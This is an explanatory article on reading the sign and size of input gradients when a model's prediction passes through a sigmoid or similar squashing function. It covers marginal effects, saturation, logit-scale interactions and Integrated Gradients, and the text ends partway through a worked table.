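# Reading the sign and size of input gradients when the prediction is bounded

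## What is an input gradient, and how is it read?

An input gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input to a model that takes in several numbers and returns one. Each slope is the rate at which the output changes when that input alone moves slightly from its present value. Researchers use input gradients to explain single predictions, mostly those of neural networks, which have too many parameters for anyone to follow the calculation by eye. They usually read the sign of a slope as the direction in which the input drives the prediction, and its size as the strength of that effect. Many of these models return a probability, which cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, and this limit considerably affects how useful the reading is.

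### From inputs to a probability

Suppose a model estimates the chance that a student will pass an exam from two inputs, the hours of study h and the hours of sleep the night before, s. Like most such models it works in two stages. It first computes an unbounded score, which practitioners call the logit:

z = 1.5h + 0.4s − 7

The logit can take any value on the number line. To turn it into a probability, the model passes it through a squashing function, that is, a function that maps any real number into a bounded range. For a yes-or-no prediction the standard choice is the sigmoid,

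σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

and the model's output is p = σ(z). A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and a logit of 6 gives 0.998; negative logits mirror these values below one half. Running the formula backwards gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, so statisticians also speak of log-odds.

A student with three hours of study and seven of sleep has a logit of 0.3 and a probability of passing of about 0.574. Raising study time h from 3 to 3.01 while holding sleep s fixed increases the probability by about 0.0037, a rate of 0.37 per hour. As the change in h shrinks toward zero, this rate approaches the partial derivative of p with respect to h, written ∂p/∂h. The same calculation for sleep gives 0.10, so the input gradient of the probability at this student is (0.37, 0.10). This is called a probability gradient because it is the gradient of the output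 after squashing. The gradient of the logit, called the logit gradient, is (1.5, 0.4), the coefficients of h and s in its formula.

The same principle applies to a neural network, though the formula is far longer. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the derivative as a sum over all paths from an input to the output, where each path adds the product of the weights and local slopes along it. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes this sum for every input at once, with one forward pass to get the prediction and one backward pass from the output to the inputs.

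### The reading of 2009

The sign-and-size reading in its original form comes from Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*. Their complaint was that the tools of the day ranked inputs over a whole training set, while a user often wants to know why the model gave this answer for this case. Only decision trees, in their view, offered that. They proposed a definition that works for any classifier with a differentiable probability function. Let p(x) be the model's probability for the positive class. The explanation vector of a particular input x₀ is

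η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀

in other words the probability gradient. The sign of each entry indicates whether the prediction would rise or fall if the corresponding feature increased, and the absolute value gives the amount of influence. The whole vector points along the steepest climb toward a higher probability, and its negative shows which changes would favour the other class. For the student above, more study and more sleep both raise the predicted chance of a pass, and study does so nearly four times as fast per hour.

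The sign of an input gradient depends on which probability is differentiated. The same paper also defines the explanation vector for any number of classes, as the derivative of the probability that the input does *not* belong to its assigned class. Under this definition, a positive entry means that raising the feature would make the assigned class less likely. Anyone reusing a plot of signed gradients therefore needs to check which convention it follows.

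Baehrens and colleagues also specified that the sign describes what happens when a feature is "increased locally", a condition that later users tend to drop. At the student's slope of 0.37 per hour, a full extra hour of study adds 28 percentage points rather than 37, because the slope falls along the way. At a different input, the gradient can change sign as well as size. Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier on the Iris data, measurements of 150 flowers, to tell the species Iris versicolor from two others, and fitted a smooth approximation to it so that they could take derivatives. The explanation vectors pointed toward versicolor, whose petals are between the other two in size, so they pointed toward larger petals for Iris setosa and smaller ones for Iris virginica. Since setosa and virginica were in the same class, no single statement about the effect of petal size would have been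 right for the whole class.

Baehrens and colleagues had some evidence that the reading works, including a test on thousands of chemicals where the signs mostly matched what chemists already knew about mutagens. They also acknowledged that where the probability is flat or at its peak, the vector is zero and so has no direction.

This reading is still taught seventeen years later. In *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of his online book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Christoph Molnar teaches that increasing a pixel's colour value raises the predicted class probability if the gradient is positive and lowers it if the gradient is negative, with a stronger effect the larger the absolute value. His method is to run the image through the network, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, and display the result, either as absolute values or with positive and negative values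 shown separately. The gradient is computed for the score, but the interpretation is about the probability. This difference begins to matter when the network uses a softmax, which converts the scores for several classes into probabilities.

*Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation* (2025) uses signs in the same way. It presents a "signed saliency map" for a small program that scores a three-by-three grid of numbers against a fixed pattern. Each entry of the map shows whether increasing one cell raises or lowers the score. The centre cell x₅ appears in the scoring formula twice, once as x₅ and once as −x₅x₂, where x₂ is the cell above it. The slope of the score with respect to x₅ is therefore 1 − x₂, which is positive when x₂ is below 1 and negative when it is above 1. With x₂ = 2, as in the paper's example, an ordinary derivative gives a negative entry but doesn't show that the sign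 depends on x₂. The paper's own method works from signs alone and marks the centre with a question mark, since the direction depends on how large x₂ is.

### Two relatives

Statisticians call the probability gradient the marginal effect. *The analysis of randomized response “ever” and “last year” questions* defines it, for a continuous variable, as the instantaneous change in the response while the other variables stay constant. In a logistic regression, where the logit is a weighted sum as in the exam model, a variable with coefficient β has the marginal effect β·p·(1 − p). *A novel investigation of the influence of corporate governance* gives this form for the marginal effect on the chance that a firm receives a higher credit rating. For the student, the formula gives 1.5 × 0.574 × 0.426 ≈ 0.37, the value found above.

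Analyses differ in where they evaluate the slope. The credit-rating analysis evaluates it at the mean values of its variables. *Cultural proximity reveals a local premium in collective memory*, which models whether players answer questions correctly, computes a slope for every observation and then averages them, because log-odds are hard to interpret in substantive terms. An input gradient is computed for a single case, so it keeps the local differences that an average can cancel out.

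The other related method is the image saliency map. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took the derivative of an image classifier's class score with respect to every pixel and kept only the absolute value. For colour images, they used the largest absolute value among the colour channels. They cite the explanation vectors of 2009 as a similar technique, but their maps lose the sign. A bright spot marks a pixel to which the score is sensitive, but doesn't show whether brightening that pixel would raise or lower the score. Ancona and colleagues left saliency maps out of their comparison of methods for this reason.

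### Sensitivity and contribution

Simonyan and colleagues used a linear model to justify reading the size of the gradient as importance. If the class score is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, they wrote, the magnitude of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the entries of the gradient at that image.

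The step from weight to importance looks harmless and is not, even in the linear case. Ancona and colleagues give an example with money. A model predicts the capital C that two investments will yield in ten years:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The gradient is (1.05, 10). Someone with one more dollar to invest should put it into the second investment, which returns almost ten times as much per dollar, whatever the present holdings are. If the investor holds 100,000 dollars of the first and 1,000 of the second, the predicted total is 115,000. The first investment contributes 105,000 of that and the second contributes 10,000 (the paper prints 1,000 here, which doesn't match its total). The first therefore contributes more to the total, although the second has the larger gradient.

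The slopes 1.05 and 10 measure sensitivity: how much the output would change for a small change in an input. The amounts 105,000 and 10,000 are contributions. A contribution is the share of the difference between a prediction and a reference prediction that one credits to a single input. The reference prediction is the model's output for a baseline, in this case an investor who holds nothing. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the requirement as

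φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

where φᵢ is the contribution of input i, x the actual input and x′ the baseline. In the investment example each contribution is simply the slope multiplied by the value of the input, a product that goes by the name gradient times input. It works so neatly because the model is linear and the baseline is zero. Choose another baseline, say an investor who already holds 100,000 dollars of the first investment and none of the second, and the contributions become 0 and 10,000. The sensitivities stay at 1.05 and 10, since a gradient involves no baseline.

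Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, divide current explanation methods into sensitivity methods, which assess how small changes in the inputs affect the output, and attribution methods, which score each input's relative contribution to it. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no single map can do both, even if it only has to satisfy a weak version of local sensitivity and give contributions that add up. A gradient measures sensitivity, so reading it as a contribution may give a wrong answer even though the derivative is correct.

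### Three claims to test

The everyday reading of an input gradient combines three claims.

The sign of a nonzero gradient entry gives the direction in which the prediction moves when that input is increased slightly. Users commonly also take a negative entry to mean that the input counts against the prediction. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) notes that explanation images have long used negative gradients in this sense without, to its authors' knowledge, any formal justification. The paper also argues that the sign can depend on the chosen perturbation level, so a negative sign need not reflect a negative contribution.

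The size of an input gradient gives the strength of the input's effect. Strength can have two meanings even in a model with no squashing function, as the investment example shows. A sigmoid adds another difficulty, because an output close to its limit can change very little further, so the gradient can be small even for an input that did much to bring the output there.

The sign and size of an input gradient describe how the model's prediction responds to that input, so a positive gradient for hours of study doesn't show that studying longer would help a real student. Baehrens and colleagues state that their explanations concern the label the algorithm gives, and remain valid as explanations even if the algorithm's error is large. Sarpong and Commey class all gradient-based attributions as associational, and allow a causal reading only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors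 rarely state. Even an accurate model can have gradients that differ from the sensitivities of the real system. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables and known equations, so that they could compare the network's sensitivities with the true ones. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in held-out data, but its sensitivities could differ most from the true ones where its forecasts were best.

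## What does a sigmoid do to the sign and size of an effect?

A sigmoid multiplies every entry of the logit gradient by the same positive number, which depends only on the prediction. An effect therefore has the same sign on the probability as on the logit, but its size shrinks as the prediction nears 0 or 1.

### The factor p(1 − p)

By the chain rule, the slope of the prediction p = σ(z) with respect to an input xⱼ is a product of two slopes:

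∂p/∂xⱼ = σ′(z) · ∂z/∂xⱼ

Here ∂z/∂xⱼ is an entry of the logit gradient and σ′(z) is the slope of the sigmoid at the current logit. Differentiating σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) gives

σ′(z) = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))² = [1 / (1 + e^(−z))] · [e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))] = p(1 − p)

because the left bracket equals p and the right bracket equals 1 − p. The result is

probability gradient = p(1 − p) × logit gradient

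The derivation holds even when z is not a weighted sum, so it covers any neural network whose last step is a sigmoid. The factor reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls toward zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

The two-input model p = σ(2a − b) is small enough to work through by hand. Its logit gradient is (2, −1) everywhere. With b fixed at 1, three values of a give the following slopes.

| a | Logit | p | p(1 − p) | Slope in a | Slope in b |
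|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.500 | −0.250 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 | 0.090 | −0.045 |
| 3.5 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | −0.0025 |

The slope in a is positive in every row and the slope in b is negative, as in the logit. A sigmoid cannot reverse an effect, so if the sign of a probability gradient flips between two inputs, the sign of the logit's gradient must have flipped too. The computed gradient can lose its sign only through rounding. In single-precision arithmetic, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 1 once the logit passes about 17, and the computed gradient is then zero.

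The sigmoid also preserves the ratios between slopes within a row. In each row, the slope in a is twice as large as the slope in b and has the opposite sign. For a single case, therefore, the logit and the probability give the same ranking of the inputs when differentiated, and the same heat map if its strongest entry is scaled to full brightness.

The sizes of probability gradients are not directly comparable between cases, because they depend on the confidence of each prediction as well as on the input's effect. The slope in a is a hundred times larger at p = 0.500 than at p = 0.998, although a enters the formula in the same way in both cases. Differences in confidence can easily outweigh differences in effect. An input with a logit slope of 8 at p = 0.998 has a probability slope of 0.020, while an input with a logit slope of 0.5 at p = 0.5 has a probability slope of 0.125.

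Medical data show the same pattern. Norton and Dowd (2018), in *Log Odds and the Interpretation of Logit Models*, fitted a logistic regression to 16,278 American adults under 65 to predict whether they take any prescription drug, using age, sex and insurance status. Age has the same coefficient for everybody, 0.0388 per year. With the published coefficients, an extra year adds about 0.005 to the predicted probability for an uninsured man of 20, where the prediction is 16%, and nearly 0.010 at 64, where it is about 50%. For an insured woman, the effect falls from 0.009 at 20, where the prediction is 60%, to 0.004 at 64, where it is 89%. The model has no term that lets the effect of age differ between the two groups, so the difference in slopes comes from the sigmoid.

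### What an average over cases measures

Averaging the probability gradient over a dataset gives the average marginal effect:

average marginal effect of xⱼ = (1/n) · Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ

where i runs over the n cases. Each case enters with the weight p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a yes/no outcome with probability p, so uncertain cases count most. If the dataset consisted of the three rows in the table, the average slope in a would be 0.198. The case at p = 0.500 supplies 84% of that total and the case at p = 0.998 less than 1%.

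The weighting is correct for estimating how far a small increase in a would shift the average prediction in this group. The weighted average is a poor summary of how the model uses an input, especially in a neural network, where the logit gradient varies from case to case. Suppose an input has a logit slope of +2 in ninety cases, all at p = 0.998, and −2 in ten cases, all at p = 0.5. The average marginal effect is −0.046, even though increasing the input raises the score in nine cases out of ten. The average logit slope is +1.6.

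The slope at the mean of the inputs can differ greatly from the average slope. The three rows have a mean of a = 2 and b = 1, where the slope in a is 0.090, less than half of the average slope. In a linear model without interactions, both equal the coefficient. According to *FormulaCompiler.jl and Margins.jl* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, researchers increasingly favour the average slope, even though it takes n calculations rather than one, because the average case may not represent anyone. *Marginal Effects* (2019), a guide by Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski for readers of the medical journal JAMA, gives the example of a patient who is 50% pregnant. The slope at the mean is still used in machine learning. *NIMO* (2025), which proposes an interpretable neural model, defines its effects this way after standardising the inputs to have a mean of zero. It acknowledges that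 for a highly nonlinear function, this slope may not reflect how relevant an input is.

An average marginal effect depends on which cases it covers as well as on the formula. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), which deals with models of how social networks change, requires analysts to state which situations an average covers. It distinguishes situations that could follow directly from an observed network from those the fitted model typically passes through between observations. For a classifier, the average depends on the test set, so adding many easy cases pulls every average marginal effect toward zero without changing the model.

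### Changes that are not small

The slope of the sigmoid changes as the logit moves. Differentiating p(1 − p) = p − p² once more gives

d²p/dz² = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

If the logit has a constant slope w in an input, the second derivative of p in that input is w²p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). This is positive when p is below 0.5, so each equal increase in the input adds more to p than the last, and negative when p is above 0.5, so each adds less. Unless p starts at 0.5, raising the input therefore has a different size of effect on p than lowering it by the same amount.

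In the middle row of the worked model's table, a = 2 and p = 0.953. Multiplying the slope by a one-unit change in a gives an estimated change in p of 0.090 in either direction. Raising a to 3 actually increases p by 0.041, and lowering it to 1 decreases p by 0.222. The linear estimate is therefore more than twice the true gain and less than half the true loss, and for the increase it gives a probability of 1.043, which is impossible. For a change of 0.1 in a, the estimate is 0.0090, compared with a true gain of 0.0083 and a true loss of 0.0099, which is close enough for most purposes.

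Adding the second derivative gives an estimated gain of 0.009 and an estimated loss of 0.172 for the one-unit steps. Both estimates are closer to the true values but still some way off. At p = 0.5 the second derivative is zero and the effects are symmetric, but the linear estimate is still wrong. It gives 0.5 for a unit change in a, while the true change is 0.381 in either direction.

When the logit is linear in the input, approximation is unnecessary, because adding w·h to the logit multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(w·h). Raising a by one multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. From p = 0.953 the odds go from 20 to 1 up to 148 to 1, which is a probability of 0.993. For other models one can simply run the model twice. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend this and define the forward marginal effect as

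fME = f(xⱼ + h, the other inputs) − f(xⱼ, the other inputs)

where f is the model's prediction and h the chosen step. They want analysts to abandon derivatives in its favour. Computing a derivative requires no step size, they point out, but people interpret it as the effect of a step, usually of one unit, and the error creeps in there. In their illustration, the tangent of a curved prediction function misses the true value after one unit by almost as much as the prediction actually changes.

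The derivative is a rate per unit at a single point, so it may not match the effect of a one-unit step. The forward effect has a different drawback, which is that it depends on the step size h. For the case at p = 0.953, the effect of a is +0.041, −0.222 or another value depending on the step, so an analyst has to choose a step and report it. Scholbeck and colleagues advise choosing a step that suits the question and the scale of the input. For example, a one-kilogram change in body weight is a step of 1 if the data are in kilograms and 1,000 if they are in grams. They also mention one standard deviation as an option.

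A large step can also move the input outside the region covered by the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on a single input between −5 and 5 with a noisy quadratic outcome, then computed forward effects with a step of 1. For inputs above 4, the step ended outside the training range, and the effects were irregular and unfit for interpretation. They advise shortening the step, or dropping the case if it was already outside the range before the step. Tree models also give the clearest reason for using steps. Their predictions are piecewise constant, so the derivative is zero at almost every input, while a step of reasonable length may cross a jump in the prediction.

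A forward effect gives the end of the journey but not its shape. To recover some of that, Scholbeck and colleagues add a non-linearity measure, which compares the prediction along the step with the straight line between its two ends. It works like the R² of a regression, so 1 means that the line fits perfectly. For the worked model at a = 2 it comes to about 0.80 for the step down and 0.65 for the step up. The step up changes the prediction far less, but the change is more bent, since most of it happens early. (The exact change also equals the average slope along the step multiplied by its length, an identity on which the attribution method Integrated Gradients builds.)

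### Inputs that cannot change slightly

A small change has no meaning for some inputs, such as whether a patient has diabetes or how many complaints a customer has filed. A network accepts 0.01 for either input and backpropagation returns a slope, but no real case lies between the permitted values.

Let b in the worked model be a yes/no input and hold a at 2. For a case with b = 1 the slope in b is −0.045, and for a case with b = 0, where p is 0.982, the slope is −0.018. Switching b from 0 to 1 lowers the probability by 0.029. The two gradients describe the same switch from its two ends, and one overstates it by half while the other understates it by 40%. Norton and Dowd avoid this by using a plain difference for yes/no inputs, which they call the incremental effect:

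Pr(y = 1 | x = 1) − Pr(y = 1 | x = 0)

For inputs with several categories, the common practice is to set every case to a reference category and then switch it to each of the others. Scholbeck and colleagues object that both predictions may then be for cases that don't exist. They instead compare the prediction for each case's observed category with the prediction after changing it, which also reduces the risk of moving outside the data.

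With counts, even the smallest possible change is often too large for the gradient to estimate its effect accurately. If a is the number of complaints, a case with two complaints can only move to one or three, which changes the probability by −0.222 or +0.041. The slope of 0.090, read as nine percentage points per complaint, matches neither change. The sign is still safe to read because the logit rises steadily with a.

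### Interactions from an additive score

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. The logit 2a − b contains no interaction, since a unit of a adds 2 whatever b is. The probability does contain one. Differentiating p first in a and then in b gives

∂²p/∂a∂b = −2 · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

where −2 is the product of the logit slopes 2 and −1. The expression is zero only at p = 0.5, and it changes sign there. At a = 2 and b = 1, with p = 0.953, raising b to 2 more than doubles the slope in a, from 0.090 to 0.210, because it brings the prediction back toward the steep middle of the curve. At a = −1 and b = 1, with p = 0.047, raising b to 2 cuts the slope in a from 0.090 to 0.035, because it pushes the prediction further into the lower tail. So an analyst who looked only at confident positive predictions would conclude that b strengthens the effect of a, and one who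 looked only at confident negative predictions would conclude the opposite.

*Interactions in Logit Regressions* (Simonsohn, 2017) explains this with the decision to buy a house. Suppose that the probability of buying depends on how much you like the house and how good an investment it is, and that these add up in the logit. A slightly better investment hardly matters if you love the house, because you will probably buy it anyway, but it can tip the decision if you are lukewarm. In Simonsohn's numerical example, one more unit of liking adds 15 percentage points to the probability when the investment score is −2 and 23 points when it is −1, a difference of +8 points. In the upper half of the curve, the corresponding difference is −8. He calls such interactions mechanical because they come from the shape of the curve, and calls them conceptual only when one input really alters the influence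 of the other.

The same arithmetic affects policy evaluation. In *Interaction Terms in Nonlinear Models*, Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd (2012) consider a treatment group and a control group before and after a reform. Their model uses the normal curve in place of the sigmoid. The passing of time adds 1 to both groups' scores, and being in the treatment group adds 2. If the control group starts at a score of −1, its probability rises by 0.34, while the treatment group starts at 1 and gains only 0.14. The difference between these gains looks like an effect of the reform, although the model contains none.

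Many models also include an explicit product term, β₁₂x₁x₂, and then the two kinds of interaction mix. With v₁ = β₁ + β₁₂x₂ and v₂ = β₂ + β₁₂x₁ for the logit slopes of the two inputs, the full interaction is

∂²p/∂x₁∂x₂ = β₁₂ · p(1 − p) + v₁v₂ · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

The term with β₁₂ has the same sign everywhere, but the other term can have either sign and may be larger. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, concluded that the interaction effect can have the opposite sign to the interaction term. They also noted that standard software did not compute the statistical significance of the interaction effect.

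Researchers often missed this. The same authors reviewed 13 economics journals and found 72 articles from 1980 to 2000 with interaction terms in nonlinear models. *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* (Norton, Wang and Ai, 2004) reports that none of them interpreted the coefficient correctly. In sociology, Mize's *Nonlinear Interaction Effects* examined 53 articles in the *American Sociological Review* from 2004 to 2016 and found that 50 judged the interaction by the product coefficient alone.

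Norton and colleagues predicted whether 12,365 American adults visited a doctor's office during 2000. Age and education both raised the chance, and the coefficient on their product was negative and statistically significant. The full interaction averaged −0.0003 but ranged from −0.0006 to +0.0002. It was negative for everyone with a predicted chance near 0.8 and positive for about half of those near 0.2. The two groups differ because, when both inputs raise the logit, the curve's contribution to the interaction changes sign at a predicted chance of one half. It is negative above one half, which adds to the negative product term, and positive below, which works against it.

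Researchers disagree about whether to include the curve's contribution in the answer. Ai and Norton want researchers to compute the full effect for each observation, and Simonsohn says they report the average. He also relays the econometrician William Greene's objection that averaging effects of +0.11 and −0.08 gives +0.015, which describes neither. Greene would plot the effect for every value instead. Simonsohn thinks the right measure depends on the question. Suppose a school texts parents when a pupil misses homework. If it wants to know how many more A grades the texts will produce, the full effect on the probability is the right measure, because strong pupils who would have got an A anyway cannot gain. If grades only stand in for involvement in class, the logit coefficient is the better guide, because strong pupils may have become more involved without any change in their grades.

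His argument requires the influences to add up on the logit scale. A model's good fit supports this assumption about the world but doesn't prove it. Two influences that add up under one squashing function will generally show a small interaction under another.

### Other squashing functions

The same derivation holds for any smooth, strictly increasing squashing function s, with s′(z) replacing p(1 − p) as the shrinking factor. The function still preserves the signs of the gradients and their ratios within a case.

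The hyperbolic tangent maps the logit to a value t between −1 and 1, and its slope is 1 − t². It is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid, tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, so it flattens at half the sigmoid's distance from zero. At a logit of 3, its slope is 0.010, compared with 0.045 for the sigmoid.

The probit model, common in economics, uses the cumulative normal distribution, whose slope is the bell curve. After rescaling, this distribution is almost indistinguishable from the sigmoid. Norton and Dowd give the rule of thumb that logit coefficients are about 1.6 times as large as probit ones, and note that the sigmoid approaches its limits a little more slowly. An additive probit score also creates interactions that change sign at p = 0.5. However, a given change in the probit score does not multiply the odds by a constant factor, so there is no equally simple formula for finite changes.

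Hard clipping, unlike the sigmoid, follows a straight line between 0 and 1 and cuts off everything beyond. *Rethinking Log Odds* (2022) uses such a function to approximate the sigmoid, and the version with the least squared error is straight for logits between about −2.6 and 2.6. Within that range, the worked model's slope in a would be 0.385 everywhere, so one could compare cases directly. Unit steps that stayed within the range would have the effect the gradient indicates, and no artificial interactions would appear. Outside the range, the gradient is exactly zero, so it shows neither the sign nor the size of the effect. This happens at a = 2 and b = 1, where the sigmoid still gives a small positive slope.

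### Log-odds or probability?

An analyst can state the effect of an input as a change in log-odds, using the logit gradient, or as a change in probability. If the analyst also gives p, readers can convert the logit gradient for a single case to the probability gradient by multiplying by p(1 − p), and convert back by dividing. The two measures can lead to different conclusions when people compare cases, average over them or act on the numbers.

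One argument for using log-odds is that the score often has a simpler structure. *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023), which studies a method for dividing a prediction among its inputs, proposes explaining classifiers before the sigmoid, on the grounds that probabilities are inherently non-additive while analysts often treat logits as additive. In the worked model, the logit gradient is (2, −1) for every case, which completely and correctly describes how the score uses its inputs. The probability gradient must be computed separately for each case, and it mixes this description with the model's confidence.

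The choice between log-odds and probability can change which inputs seem to matter. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) plots the contributions of many inputs over many cases, once in log-odds and once rescaled to probability, and the order of the important inputs differs between the plots. Multiplying all of a case's contributions by one factor cannot reorder them within that case. The order therefore probably changes because the cases are pooled, and confident cases count for much less on the probability scale.

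The drawback of log-odds is that few people can use them. *Rethinking Log Odds* considers a coefficient that multiplies the odds by five. To apply it to a 10% risk, a reader has to convert the risk to odds of 0.111, multiply to get 0.556, and convert back to a risk of 36%. The same coefficient would raise a 50% risk to 83%. Norton and Dowd add that readers often mistake odds ratios for risk ratios, and that the two differ markedly once the baseline risk exceeds about 10%.

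Norton and Dowd raise a more serious problem with comparing models. A logistic regression can only estimate a coefficient divided by the standard deviation of whatever the inputs leave unexplained. Adding useful inputs shrinks that standard deviation and inflates all the other coefficients, even if the new inputs are unrelated to the old ones. In a simulation with 10,000 cases, they added two independent inputs to a model with three. The coefficient of one of the original inputs rose from 1.0 to 3.7, and its odds ratio from 2.7 to 38.7, while its average marginal effect hardly changed, from 0.197 to 0.203. The fuller model makes more confident predictions, so its smaller values of p(1 − p) cancel the larger coefficient. A large logit gradient may therefore show only that a model is more confident, so comparing the size of logit gradients between two networks is as unreliable as comparing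 probability gradients between two cases.

The cancellation holds on average but not necessarily for an individual. Doubling both coefficients of the worked model to 4 and −2 keeps every prediction on the same side of one half. At a = 2 and b = 1, the slope in a falls from 0.090 to 0.010 because the prediction moves further into the sigmoid's flat tail. At a = 0.75 and b = 1, where p was 0.62 before the doubling, the slope rises from 0.47 to 0.79.

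Norton and Dowd generally recommend average effects on the probability, except in case–control studies. These studies recruit fixed numbers of sick and healthy people, so the predicted probabilities do not reflect how common the disease is. Effects on the probability are therefore meaningless without further data, though odds ratios remain usable. A classifier trained on artificially balanced classes has the same problem. Under the JAMA guide, authors should also report the baseline risk, since an increase of one percentage point matters much more when the baseline is 2% than when it is 80%.

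Radean, who wrote a Stata command for computing interactions, prefers probabilities at clearly defined steps to derivatives, because a one-unit increase is easier to explain than an undefined "very small" change. When asked whether Ai and Norton's method for interactions was the only correct one, Gelman (2013) replied that no single summary of a nonlinear function is complete and that different quantities suit different contexts. For a gradient explanation of one prediction, this favours giving the logit gradient together with p, and adding the change in probability for any step a user might actually take. An average marginal effect published alone cannot be converted between the logit and probability scales, because the individual values of p(1 − p) are lost in the sum.

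## Why can an input that decided the prediction have a gradient near zero?

An input can raise a prediction substantially and then reach a region where increasing the input slightly more has almost no effect. The gradient there is close to zero, even though the input accounts for most of the prediction. Researchers call this flat region saturation.

A function of one input is enough to produce it:

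f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) therefore equals x below 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At x = 2, the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. Setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0, so the whole output is due to x. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to show that a gradient can fail as a measure of contribution. The gradient is still correct as a measure of sensitivity, because lowering x by up to 1 doesn't change the output.

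### At the output or inside the network

Differentiating the logit instead of the probability removes the effect of the sigmoid's saturation. In the worked model p = σ(2a − b), at a = 2 and b = 1, the logit's slope in a is 2, while the probability's is 0.090.

Using the logit's gradient does not help if the flattening happens earlier in the calculation. Suppose the model first passes a through the function f above, so that the logit is 2f(a) − b. At a = 2 and b = 1, the logit is 1 and the probability is 0.73, which is well away from the sigmoid's flat ends, but the logit gradient is (0, −1). Setting a to 0 would lower the probability to 0.27, below one half, so a decided the prediction even though its gradient is exactly zero for both the logit and the probability. Anyone reading the gradient as importance would conclude that only b mattered.

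If the probability gradient is tiny but the logit gradient is not, the saturation is at the output. If both are tiny, the network may have saturated internally or the input may have been irrelevant, and it is impossible to tell which from the gradient alone.

The output of a language model can saturate because the model is often nearly certain of the next or missing word. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) studied how six models of up to 3.2 billion parameters choose between German definite articles such as *der* and *die*. They hid the article in a sentence and computed gradients for the correct one. The models often gave the correct article such a high probability that these gradients were near zero, which made training the analysis method unstable. Drechsel and colleagues therefore trained it on gradients for a wrong article, which a model usually gives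 a much lower probability.

These were gradients with respect to the model's weights, not its inputs, and Drechsel and colleagues mention the problem only to explain a design choice. But the same cause affects input gradients, because backpropagation reaches both weights and inputs through the output layer. The usual training loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the target word. Its slope with respect to that word's logit is −(1 − p), which is −0.01 at p = 0.99 and −0.99 at p = 0.01. As the logit changes, the log probability therefore flattens only when p is near 1, while the probability also flattens when p is near 0.

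### Scaled images in an Inception network

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) examined how common saturation is in an Inception network, which has 22 layers and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. One photograph scored 0.9938 for "reflex camera", but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When the researchers blacked out parts of those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966, which suggests that the pixels with the largest gradients had contributed almost nothing to the classification.

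They then multiplied all the pixel values of an image by a number α, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). For thirty randomly chosen images, they plotted the probability of the top class against α. Every curve flattened as α increased, most of them by about α = 0.2. The softmax alone could have caused this, so they also plotted the scores before the softmax, called logits. These flattened too, as did the activations in the intermediate layers. The flattening appeared even in images whose final probability was well below 1. Switching from the probability to the logit therefore does not remove the saturation in this network.

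The curves are weaker evidence about single pixels than they look. Changing α moves all the pixels at once, and at the original image the slope of the curve is

dF/dα = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

where F is the score and xᵢ the value of pixel i. The sum can be near zero because every gradient is tiny, or because large positive and negative terms cancel. A good classifier should also tolerate a change in brightness, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. For the camera photograph they did plot the average size of the pixel gradients as well, and it was nearly zero at high values of α, but this was for the probability and not for the score before the softmax.

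Some networks saturate more than others. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, the output levelled off only between α = 0.9 and α = 1. A well-trained network can still saturate, even though saturation slows training. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that this is because the gradients of important features flatten only after the network has learned those features, when the input is already far from the decision boundary.

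### Integrated Gradients, step by step

If the slope at the end of the journey is uninformative, one can use the slopes along the way. This is the idea of Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in the same paper. The user first chooses a baseline x′, such as a black image, and draws a straight line from it to the actual input x. The method computes the gradient at many points on this line and averages it for each input. It then multiplies each average by the distance that the input travelled:

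IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average slope, and α is again the fraction of the way from baseline to input.

For the worked model at a = 2 and b = 1, the baseline is a = 0 and b = 0, where the probability is 0.5. These are the slopes at five evenly spaced points on the line between them.

| α | a | b | p | Slope in a | Slope in b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
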